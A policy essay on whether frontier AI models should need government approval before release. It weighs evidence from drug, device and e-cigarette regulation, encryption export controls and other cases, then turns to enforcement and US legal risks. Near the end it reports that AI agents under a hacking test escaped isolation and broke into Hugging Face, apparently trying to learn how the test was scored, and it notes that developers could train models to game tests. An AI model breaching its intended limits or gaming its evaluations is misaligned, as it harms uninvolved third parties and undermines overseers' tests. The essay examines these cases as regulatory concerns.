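A national approval law usually applies to every company at once, so researchers have no similar group of exempt companies to compare them with. They can compare the years before and after the law, but other things change too. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) lists several other possible reasons why American companies introduced fewer new drugs after Congress tightened the law in 1962. Scientists may already have found the drugs that were easiest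 to discover. Better laboratory tests for toxicity and birth defects had made development more expensive, and careful companies might have used them even without the law. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and drug companies. Stanley Lebergott, an economist, told Congress that this fear would have reduced the number of adventurous new drugs even if the FDA had done nothing.

Another country can serve as an imperfect comparison. A British company that hopes to sell a drug in the United States has to satisfy the FDA, so a stricter American law can also reduce the number of new drugs in Britain.

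Simple counts of new products ignore quality. A cure for a common cancer and a slightly altered sedative each count as one new drug. If a rule keeps nine useless drugs and one cure off the market, the count falls by ten, the same as if it had kept out ten cures. Patents are another common measure, but many patented inventions never become products.

### New drugs before and after 1962

The 1962 amendments required proof that drugs worked and gave the FDA control over human trials. Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

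To estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1948–62. It used the number of prescriptions Americans filled, their spending on doctors and the number of drugs companies had already introduced. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies actually introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments. After subtracting the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he concluded that the amendments cost patients as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs would have. He did not count any benefit from safer drugs.

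The FDA first replied that the missing drugs didn't matter much. Its head, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. Peltzman had already checked for this in the American Medical Association's drug reviews. On a deliberately harsh reading, 16 of the 80 reviewed drugs from 1960–62 were ineffective or poor value, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. If those shares held for all new drugs, the number of good ones still fell from about 33 a year to about 15.

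Sales figures also suggest that important drugs were missing. Grabowski and colleagues found that drugs introduced in the previous five years made up 20% of drug sales in 1961 but only 5.5% in 1971.

However, Peltzman's calculation covered only drugs with new active ingredients. The number of other new products, mostly combinations of existing drugs, fell from 298 a year to 94. The medical association's reviewers often criticized combinations, so the amendments may have prevented a lot of waste that Peltzman left out.

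Schmidt also argued that new drugs had become rarer in Britain, France and Germany, which had not adopted the American amendments. Grabowski and colleagues tested this by comparing the United States with Britain, which began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require proof that they worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two. The researchers' statistical models produced similar estimates, between 1.8 and 2.3.

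Peltzman therefore probably blamed the amendments for too much, but they still seem to have roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That estimate depends on only two years of British data from before 1962. It could be too low, because British companies also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America, or too high, if something else hurt American research but not British research.

### The first device of its kind

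In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern compared the first company to seek approval for a new kind of medical device with the companies that followed. The pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review, which implies waits of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for followers. Stern estimated that this delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

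Stern found that reviewers' need to understand a new technology explained little of the delay in approving it. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA first approved one in 1983. From 1998 it put some modified versions in a new product category, and these still took longer to approve, although reviewers had known the technology for years.

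The main problem seems to have been that neither the company nor the FDA knew what evidence an application should contain. Stern examined nine kinds of device for which the FDA had published guidance on what to submit. Companies that applied after the guidance came out waited about 40% less, a reduction of 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

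A pioneer therefore pays to work out the tests, and its competitors benefit. An AI authority could reduce this burden by publishing its requirements, including the abilities and safeguards it will examine, before the first developer applies. It should keep some test questions secret, because a developer who knew them all could train a model to pass the test without making it any safer.

### Devices that moved to lighter rules

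The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower risk class while leaving similar types where they are. This gives researchers the comparison that Peltzman lacked. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 device types, including some soft contact lenses, that the FDA moved on its own initiative from class III to class II. Their makers could then use the easier 510(k) route instead of seeking full approval. Rogers also studied dozens of lower-risk types, such as ventilator tubing, that moved from class II to class I, where makers generally only register their facilities.

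The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose companies filed 8 patents a year on a device before its reclassification and 24 a year afterwards, while patents on similar devices rose from 8 to 10. The estimated effect is 14 patents a year, because two of the 16 additional patents would probably have come anyway. Rogers used three comparison groups: devices with similar earlier records, devices for similar medical problems, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. Before the change, the reclassified devices had followed much the same trends as the comparison groups.

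| Outcome | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Large increase; patents and FDA submissions rose 140–315% | Up 62%, but not a clear result in the preferred comparison |
| New companies | Up 600% in FDA submissions, from 0.1 a year | Up 72% in patent data |
| Price of related medical procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Hospitalizations linked to the device | Possible increase, not statistically clear | Down 61–71% |

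The extra patents after the move to class II were substantive. Later patents cited them two to three times as often, and investors valued them about twice as highly. The 600% increase was from a low base, from about one new company per device type per decade to seven.

Surprisingly, class I devices became safer after the FDA stopped reviewing them. Rogers attributes this mainly to liability. In the 1990s, makers could often cite 510(k) clearance as a defense in court. Makers of class I devices lost that defense, so they had more reason to prevent injuries. Serious injuries fell less among small companies, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy, as Shavell's theory predicts. In 2015 the FDA moved another group of devices to class I, but their makers had already lost the legal protection, and safety did not change.

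Rogers's results therefore support replacing review with liability for some products, but they don't show that removing review alone makes products safer. The FDA also chose devices it already thought suitable for lighter rules, so the same change might go badly for a poorly understood device.

Age seems to matter for this reason. Rogers estimates that moving a device from class III to class II tends to make it less safe if it has been around for less than about 30 years, and safer if it has been around longer. For moves from class II to class I, the cutoff is about 63 years. These figures are rough, and a software developer can learn more in a year than an implant maker can. But companies have sold frontier language models for only about six years, and the models keep gaining abilities that nobody has had time to study.

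### Approval as a source of trust

Approval can also create demand. Suppose hospitals would pay $1,000 for a device that works and nothing for one that doesn't. If half the devices on sale work and hospitals can't tell which, they will pay about $500. A company whose working device costs $700 to make will stay out of the market. If an authority tests the devices and approves only those that work, the company can sell its device for more than it costs to make.

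Peltzman accepted in a footnote that a law could increase the number of new drugs in this way, but found no sign that the 1962 amendments had done so. The best evidence for the effect comes from coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied the stents that American and European hospitals used from 2004 to 2013. European certification covered safety, while the FDA also wanted evidence that a stent worked well, which often meant a large trial.

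Many stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers were still running trials for the FDA. As those trials went on, European doctors used the stents more, and their use became steadier. Neither change happened with stents not in American trials. The doctors seem to have learned from the evidence that the FDA required.

Grennan and Town then estimated what share of patients who had an X-ray examination of their heart arteries would get a stent under different testing rules. The share was 12.5% with no testing, 24% with European testing, and 29% with another 18 months of American-style trials. The 12.5% estimate is the least certain, because Europe always required some testing and the estimate assumes that companies would have offered the same stents at the same prices.

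Getting this information meant less choice and longer waits for patients. American doctors had an average of 11 stents to choose from, compared with 39 in Europe, and got new ones about 10 months later. Even so, Grennan and Town calculated that the best policy was to require 16 or 17 more months of trials than Europe did, which was close to American practice. Their conclusion differs from Peltzman's, but they studied a different product and period.

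Quick learning after release can justify less testing before it, as in the model by Henry and colleagues. But Grennan and Town found that European doctors learned almost nothing about stents from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which patients did well with which stent. If doctors had learned as much from ordinary use as from a trial, the extra testing before sale would have been unnecessary, and the total benefit from stents could have been up to 18% higher.

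Europe has since tightened its rules for medical devices. Certifying one now takes a median of about 19 to 22 months, according to an industry survey in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. It is too early to say whether the extra trust is worth the delay.

Supporters of approval also hope it will steer research toward safer designs, since companies have a reason to build products that pass the tests they expect, but there is little evidence that it does. Rogers found that patents were about twice as likely to emphasize safety after a device moved to class I, so the threat of lawsuits seems to have been a better incentive there than the review it replaced.

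Trust could affect demand for some uses of AI. In interviews for *Stuck in translation*, people working on digital health named both a lack of relevant regulation and the complexity of existing rules as obstacles. Anyone can try a chatbot and see whether it writes well, but a hospital can't easily find out how often it will give bad advice about a rare disease. Approval that covered such errors might persuade more hospitals to buy. Demand would probably rise less if approval covered only catastrophic misuse, because hospitals don't choose a model based on whether it could help someone else build a weapon.

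### The advantage to large companies

An approval rule could leave the total amount of innovation unchanged but shift it to large companies. If an application costs $20 million, it uses 2% of a $1 billion research budget but 40% of a $50 million one. Large companies are also more likely to have employees who know what the authority wants.

In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon found that large multinational companies accounted for a larger share of drug innovation after 1962. In Stern's data, the proportion of companies short of money was 25–52% lower among pioneers than among followers. When the devices Rogers studied moved from class III to class II, submissions from the companies with the least experience of FDA review rose by about 850%, while submissions from those with the most rose by only about 50%.

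This gives established companies another selfish reason to support what Huber called gatekeepers. The economist Bruce Yandle, whom the GW Regulatory Studies Center cites, compared such support to support for restrictions on alcohol sales. Baptists backed the restrictions on moral grounds, while bootleggers backed them because they profited from illegal sales. The heads of large AI companies who have backed approval could be sincere about the risks and still benefit from an approval requirement.

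Secret requirements make the problem worse. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that the White House showed its unpublished framework for voluntary reviews to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

Exempting small developers would protect competition but leave any dangerous models they build unchecked. Rogers suggests requiring small device companies to carry liability insurance when their devices move to lighter rules. For AI, the authority could also lend small developers computing power for tests or waive their fees, which would reduce their disadvantage without excusing them from review.

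### Castro's case against approval for AI

A White House adviser suggested that developers might have to prove advanced models safe before release. In May 2026, Daniel Castro, who writes for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, argued against the idea in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*.

Castro first argues that models shouldn't be compared with drugs, because a drug acts on the body, whereas a model is an information product, more like software or a book. American law generally punishes fraud and defamation after publication instead of making authors ask permission. But a model can do more than convey information, such as break into a hospital's computers, and the FDA already reviews software that looks for signs of stroke. Punishment afterwards also deters less when the harm could exceed the developer's assets. Castro's argument is stronger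 against a ban on publishing open weights, because American courts have sometimes treated source code as protected speech.

Developers often take only months to produce a model, while Castro says the FAA's safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A review that long would be disastrous for AI. Very slow decisions discourage investment. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* cites research on genetically modified crops in which companies suspended investment when decisions took longer than six years. But AI reviews don't have to take that long. With tests during training and a deadline for the decision, the final review could take a few weeks. The drug and device studies support Castro's claim that approval can slow innovation, but they don't measure how much a 30-day review would slow it.

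Castro also fears that officials who could block a company's new model might use that power politically, to punish the company or change its products' output. Castro mentions the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which the government would have had more leverage under an approval law. This is a serious risk, and a deadline would not remove it. Congress could require published standards and written reasons for decisions, and let developers appeal to a court. Political pressure is also possible without an approval law because, as Castro points out, the government can pressure developers through its contracts with them.

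Foreign competition is a harder problem. Castro argues that other countries will keep producing frontier models, and that determined criminals will download open ones from abroad. An American rule could cover foreign models that companies sell in the United States, just as the FDA's rules cover imported drugs. China has its own registration system for public AI services. But no American authority can stop someone from downloading a model from a foreign website. Holding back a dangerous American model would give defenders up to six months to prepare if foreign open models were six months behind the American frontier, but almost no time if they were level with it.

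Castro would rather address cybersecurity by fixing the weak systems that criminals already attack. Governments should do that anyway, but repairs take time, and delaying a model's release could give hospitals and power companies a chance to make them. More secure software also wouldn't address other dangers, such as models helping people make biological weapons.

Castro's alternative to approval is more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, and voluntary partnerships with developers. An approval authority would need the same testing expertise, so this is a sensible first step under either policy. But a company could refuse a voluntary test that threatened to delay its most valuable model, which is also a weakness of METR's reviews.

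Castro gives good reasons to worry about innovation but does not measure the effect on safety. Rogers's class I devices would be better evidence that a product can become safer without approval. Citing them would also commit Castro to supporting stronger liability for AI developers, since liability seems to be why the devices improved.

### Why AI may respond differently

A month's delay matters more for a product with a short life. If a model leads the market for six months, a 30-day hold takes up about a sixth of that time, whereas a device maker may sell the same design for years. Guidance for frontier models also goes out of date faster. The FDA could publish a list of the evidence it expected for heart valves and use it for many later applicants, but each new frontier model may have abilities that the last guidance did not cover. Every applicant could then face the delay that Stern found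 for pioneers.

On the other hand, developers of hosted models can learn from use much faster than stent makers could. They may see millions of conversations in the first week and correct a common fault within days. Grennan and Town's reasoning would therefore favor less testing before release, but only for frequent, reversible faults in hosted models.

Much of the growth in Rogers's study came from new companies. Lighter rules would be less likely to bring in many new frontier AI developers, because few companies can afford the chips. With so few developers, the effect of a rule is also hard to measure, since there is no large group of similar companies not subject to it. An authority could plan for this by, for example, randomly assigning low-risk updates to a seven-day or a 30-day review, then comparing how many problems reviewers found and how often developers dropped an update under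 each.

Another difference is whether the company has income during the review. A new drug company may have nothing to sell until the FDA approves its first product, so a delay can bankrupt it. A large AI developer can keep selling its previous model, so a delay is unlikely to end its project. A delay could still end a project at a start-up with no earlier model.

The biggest difference may be that AI models help to build their successors. Suppose a developer needs each model to make the next one and finishes a model every six months. It would build six in three years, or five if it had to wait a month for approval before using each model internally. If AI later shortened the work on each model to two months, the same wait would cut the number built in three years from 18 to 12. A slow FDA review costs a drug company time on the drug under review, while each delay here would also push back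 every later model.

That slowdown would give safety researchers more time between models, which some people would count as a benefit. Researchers would not get that time under a rule that covered only public release, because the developer could still build all 18 models and the public would get each one a month late.

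## Enforcing the requirement

An approval rule restrains only companies that would rather obey it than risk getting caught. Nearly every company that builds or flies large airliners would rather obey. Boeing and Airbus build most of these planes, in factories too big to hide, with engines from a handful of suppliers. An airline would struggle to insure an uncertified plane, and foreign airports would turn it away, because nearly every country follows common standards under a 1944 treaty.

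Airliners therefore meet five conditions that make approval easier to enforce:

- There are few producers, so officials know whom to watch.
- The work needs facilities that inspectors can find.
- Producers depend on a scarce input that a government can withhold.
- Sellers need a lawful market, because customers, banks and insurers avoid unapproved products.
- Other countries have similar rules, so a company that fails in one can't simply move to another.

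### E-cigarettes: most sales were illegal

E-cigarettes met almost none of these conditions. Under a 2009 law, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product. The company must show that the product is good for public health overall, counting both the smokers who might switch to it and the young people who might start using it. The FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016, when a huge variety was already on sale.

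GAO's *Tobacco Products* (2026) reports that the FDA received just over 1,000 applications in 2018 and 2019, and more than 25 million in the next two years. A single brand could account for thousands, since each combination of flavor, strength and size counted as a separate product. The FDA processed most of them, but reviews took an average of 507 days, and almost 132,000 applications were still pending at the end of 2025.

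By then the FDA had authorized 39 e-cigarette products, all tobacco or menthol flavored. In *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*, Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026) used checkout data from convenience stores, supermarkets and similar shops to estimate that unauthorized products made up 69.4% of e-cigarette sales by value, and 97.6% of disposable e-cigarette sales. The data left out vape shops and online sellers, so the true share could well be higher.

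Truth Initiative, an anti-smoking group, had earlier put the illegal share higher, at 86%, when the FDA had authorized only 34 products. The drop since then doesn't necessarily mean that enforcement improved, because the FDA authorized Juul's products in July 2025, which made many existing sales legal.

Customers often wanted products the FDA had not authorized. In figures from Schoute and colleagues, authorized products made up 93% of tobacco-flavored sales but none of the sales of fruit, candy and similar flavors, which were 39% of the market.

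Shops had little reason to fear selling unauthorized e-cigarettes. GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026) counts 88 Justice Department enforcement actions over four years, in a market with more than 6,000 products. Fifty of those actions only added a seller to a list of businesses breaking the rules. The FDA also sends warnings and seeks fines, and joint operations have seized millions of devices. But in February 2025 the attorney general told the federal tobacco enforcement bureau to move staff and money to other work.

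Enforcement worked better when it focused on a single brand. After the FDA acted against Esco Bars, a popular disposable e-cigarette brand, in 2023, the brand's weekly sales were 68.5% lower by the end of the year than researchers would have expected without the action. Doing the same for thousands of brands would take far more staff, and a manufacturer can release a similar product under a new name.

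In May 2026 the FDA announced that it would not prioritize action against certain unauthorized products, including e-cigarettes, while it reviewed their applications. It made exceptions for products likely to appeal to children, such as devices that look like toys. Some companies can therefore sell their products before the FDA decides whether to authorize them, which defeats much of the purpose of requiring approval. Pediatricians, health groups and parents sued the FDA over the policy in July, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*.

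Subsidiaries of the tobacco companies Altria and R.J. Reynolds have also complained that the FDA misses its legal deadline and delays their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but slow reviews do give companies that don't apply an advantage over those that do. In September the FDA said it was reviewing its application rule.

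An AI authority would receive only a few applications if it covered only frontier models, but it could end up in the FDA's position if every altered version needed its own approval. Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, hosts more than two million, many of them modified copies of others.

### Encryption: people could copy the product

Until 1996 the United States classed encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a license. Companies could generally export only products with short, 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that a graduate student in California broke one in three and a half hours in 1997.

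Stronger encryption software spread abroad despite the export rules. Philip Zimmermann wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and people abroad soon had copies. Unlicensed export was punishable by up to 51 months in prison. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case, as Charles Arthur reported in The Independent. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which the rules did not cover, took the books to Europe and scanned the code back into computers. By 1999 an industry survey had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

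Vermeer thinks the rules probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But they mostly affected companies that obeyed the law. Many American firms exported weakened products or stayed out of foreign markets, according to New America, a think tank. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* adds that manufacturers often made only the weak version to avoid maintaining two, so customers at home got it too. Vermeer notes that leftovers of this "export-grade" encryption were still causing security holes in 2023.

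The mathematician Daniel Bernstein also challenged the rules in court, after the State Department told him he needed a license to post his encryption program, Snuffle, on the internet. He won. On appeal, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, held that the regulations worked as a system for licensing speech before publication. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, Fletcher wrote that such a system may delay speech only briefly, and that the speaker must have a quick appeal in which the government has to prove its case.

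The government was already easing its controls on encryption exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* says that officials loosened the rules in 1998 and announced in September 1999 that companies could export encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review. The changes announced in 1999 took effect in January 2000.

### He Jiankui: punishment came too late

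Many laboratories have the skills to edit an embryo, and the materials are inexpensive. He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in November 2018, needed a few colleagues, willing couples and access to a fertility clinic. Chinese guidelines had barred pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003. Investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. The charge was practicing medicine illegally, because China had no specific crime for implanting gene-edited embryos. China created one in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison.

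The punishment may have deterred others, but it came after three children had been born with genetic changes they could pass on. The offender was also unusually easy to find because he wanted to be famous and told the world what he had done, whereas a scientist who wanted only to sell the service would have kept quiet.

He could not have done the work without a clinic, which suggests that clinics are a better place to apply the rule. In Britain every fertility clinic needs a license and expects inspections, so staff would risk their livelihoods by helping with such work. For AI, the nearest equivalents to clinics are the companies that rent out large numbers of chips.

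### Cruise: losing a permit after release

Driverless taxis are easy to police because they have to use public roads. In August 2023 California let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a car hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

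The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. Officials said Cruise had at first shown them video only up to the first stop, and that they had learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise employees had not pointed out the dragging.

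Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension, and its chief executive resigned the next month. It later paid about $2.1 million in fines to state and federal authorities, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on the business. General Motors stopped funding the taxis in December 2024. It blamed the cost and growing competition, but more than a year of lost service probably contributed.

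California stopped the cars without first having to win a lawsuit. An AI authority could have the same power over a model that a developer runs on its own computers, and the developer could comply within minutes. But the authority would need to hear about serious incidents promptly and check the developer's account against another source, which California did almost by luck.

### Seabed mining: the United States goes its own way

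Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered with potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Governments agreed on a permit system before anyone was mining them commercially. Under a 1982 treaty, a company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority and sponsorship from a member country. The authority has issued contracts for exploration since 2001, but by 2025 it had not finished its rules for commercial mining.

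Most conditions seem to favor enforcement. Only a few companies have the equipment, and a mining ship would have to stay in one area for months, where satellites could see it. But the United States never joined the treaty. A 1980 American law lets the government issue its own permits for mining in international waters, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed them up. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm tired of waiting for the international rules, applied through its American subsidiary within a week. In January 2026 the American agency in charge let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining permits together.

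The international authority has no navy, so it depends on its members to refuse to help companies that mine without its permit. Their refusal could still matter, because The Metals Company has planned to process its minerals in Japan, a member, and banks or shipping companies may not want to get involved in a legal dispute. But an applicant unhappy with one permit system can now try another.

AI developers could do the same if countries disagreed about approval. They would not need a ship, because a model running in one country can serve customers in most others within seconds.

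### Where frontier models can be controlled

A frontier model is easy to control while a company is training it, like an airliner still in the factory. Once someone else has a copy, the model becomes harder to control, as encryption software is.

| Condition | Training the model | Selling access to it | Using it only inside the company | Running copied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
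| Visible facilities | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not what they are doing | No |
| Scarce input | Yes, chips | Yes, at large scale | Yes, at large scale | Hardly |
| Need for a lawful market | Yes, to recover the cost | Yes | No | Only for businesses |
| Agreement among countries | Little | Little | Little | Little |

#### Chips and data centers

The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed 10,000 chips for 52 days. With cooling, that many chips might use 14 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 American homes. The largest developers use many times more. A power company would notice a customer of that size, as would anyone looking at satellite pictures of the site.

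The chips are also a scarce input. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print their finest features. A few governments can therefore decide who gets large numbers of chips, much as the American government controlled uranium.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases, to a year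 or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

This rule restricts who can use the chips and does not test whether a model is safe, but the same controls could support an approval system. A government could require data centers to check that a customer has a license before allowing a very large training run. The check would not catch every unlicensed run, since smugglers have moved some chips to China, and a developer could split a run among several data centers to make it look smaller.

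#### Copied and stolen weights

Chip controls are much less useful once a model exists. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in 53 minutes. A single server with eight advanced chips could then run it, and would be too small to detect by its power use or from satellite images.

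A developer can lose control of a model even after a limited release. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

A license for training could therefore include security conditions. Smith suggests limits on who can reach the weights, programs to catch disloyal employees, and protection built into the hardware. Another method is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take almost four days, which gives the company a chance to notice.

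#### Open weights from abroad

An authority could enforce a rule that American frontier developers need approval before publishing weights, because there are few of them and they have a lot to lose. But as Castro objects, the authority could do little to stop people downloading models from abroad. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones.

The authority would still have some influence over businesses. It could forbid cloud companies from offering an unapproved foreign model, and most would comply, because they need to stay on good terms with the government and their customers. A bank would probably not use a model its regulator had rejected. But criminals don't need to get a model from a lawful supplier, and they would be more likely than banks to cause the worst harms.

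The FDA's experience enforcing its rules on e-cigarettes is discouraging. In June 2026, ten years after bringing e-cigarettes under those rules, the agency was still proposing better ways to identify illegal foreign tobacco products. Those products at least have to pass through customs, unlike AI models. The government has used export controls on Anthropic's models, but such controls work best while a model is secret. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo written while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was in force, explains that American export rules generally do not cover software its developer has already published.

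#### Use inside the company

Internal deployment creates a different problem, partly because there is no sale to block. Officials know who the developers are and where their data centers are, but they can't tell from outside whether a computer is training a model, serving customers or running an unreleased model on the company's own work.

Serious harm can happen during testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face was not a customer and had not agreed to any risk. A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered the test.

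The break-in is awkward for supporters of approval, because authorities would require developers to run this kind of test. Authorities should probably regulate how developers conduct dangerous tests, for example by requiring them to disconnect the computers from the internet and have outsiders verify this. Biologists already work this way with dangerous microbes.

For other internal use, an authority could require developers to notify it before their employees give an unreleased model important work. It could then check those notices against the developer's records of computing use. Employees would be another source of information, and California's law on frontier developers already protects some who report serious risks. These methods would be less reliable than finding an unapproved product in a shop.

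### Legal risks in the United States

An American authority would also have to defend its decisions in court. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that an approval requirement could survive legal challenges if Congress wrote the law carefully. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, but he and Mark are frank about the obstacles.

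#### Free speech

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are machine instructions that no person can read. Critics would reply that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so its working parts cannot be separated from its expression. The Bernstein case offers limited guidance because it concerned code that people could read, and the court withdrew the opinion before it could become binding.

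If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing system would usually need four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The first three would improve any approval law. The fourth would reverse the usual burden of proof. If a judge required proof that a model was dangerous, the government would have to allow the release of many models that nobody knew how to test.

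How a court ruled on the requirement would depend largely on what the authority tested for. A test of whether a model can break into computers measures conduct, and courts tend to be lenient about rules that ignore the content of speech. A test of whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon is harder to defend, because it depends on the content of the text the model produces. The government would have to show that such a rule served a compelling purpose and was narrowly written to achieve it.

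Mark and Scher think an approval requirement for AI could survive a free-speech challenge. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from teaching conflict resolution to foreign terrorist organizations. The government did not have to prove that those organizations were about to attack the United States, so courts may accept some uncertainty about the dangers of AI. Mark and Scher expect judges to take biological weapons more seriously than the more abstract danger that people might lose control of AI. An authority that refused a model because of its political opinions would very likely lose.

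Even a win in court may not last. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper printed much of the same information.

#### The powers of agencies

The president probably cannot create a licensing system without Congress. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and AI surely qualifies. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The LawAI memo reaches the same conclusion about the president's existing powers. The Defense Production Act, for example, mainly helps the government obtain things it needs, so it is a weak basis for keeping a product off the market.

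A new law would not solve the problem of slow rulemaking, and Smith thinks speed may matter more than anything else about an AI regulator. Before issuing an important regulation, an agency normally sends a draft to the White House for up to 90 days, takes public comments for 30 to 60, and sends the final version back for up to another 90. These steps can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. By then the tests in the rule might be out of date. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt the authority from some of these steps.

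The FDA's experience with e-cigarettes is a warning against skipping public comment without permission. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the agency's repeated refusals of flavored products amounted to a rule, which it should have opened to public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the decision covered more than 1.2 million products. An AI authority that rejected every application to publish powerful model weights on the same ground could face the same challenge. It would be safer for Congress to write such a policy into law.

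### How large the penalties would have to be

Existing AI laws mostly punish failures to disclose or manage risks, since they don't require approval. California can fine a frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal in September 2025 comes closer to an approval rule. It would bar developers from releasing advanced AI systems unless they took part in a federal testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day.

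Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could earn an extra $10 million a day from a new model. Releasing it 30 days before approval would bring in $300 million. At the minimum rate in the Senate bill, the penalty for those 30 days would be $30 million, so breaking the law would be profitable even if the government always found out. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million, which would remove the expected profit if the developer had at least a 50% chance of having to pay it.

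The power to order a hosted model off the market would be more effective than most fines, as the suspension of Cruise's permits was. Published weights can't be recalled, so penalties have to deter developers from releasing them without approval. Large fines would not deter a small company that could not pay them, the same problem Shavell described with liability.

Personal penalties could help in both cases. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the heads of a few companies decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Because so few people make this decision, a law could require one named executive to sign each application and incident report. Prosecutors would then know whom to charge if the executive had lied.

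## How approval of frontier models has worked so far

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. But in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline for almost three weeks and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of its own. Both actions came within a month of an executive order that expressly ruled out licensing.

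### From Mythos to the executive order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing, but did not release the model to the public, so that these organizations could repair their own systems first.

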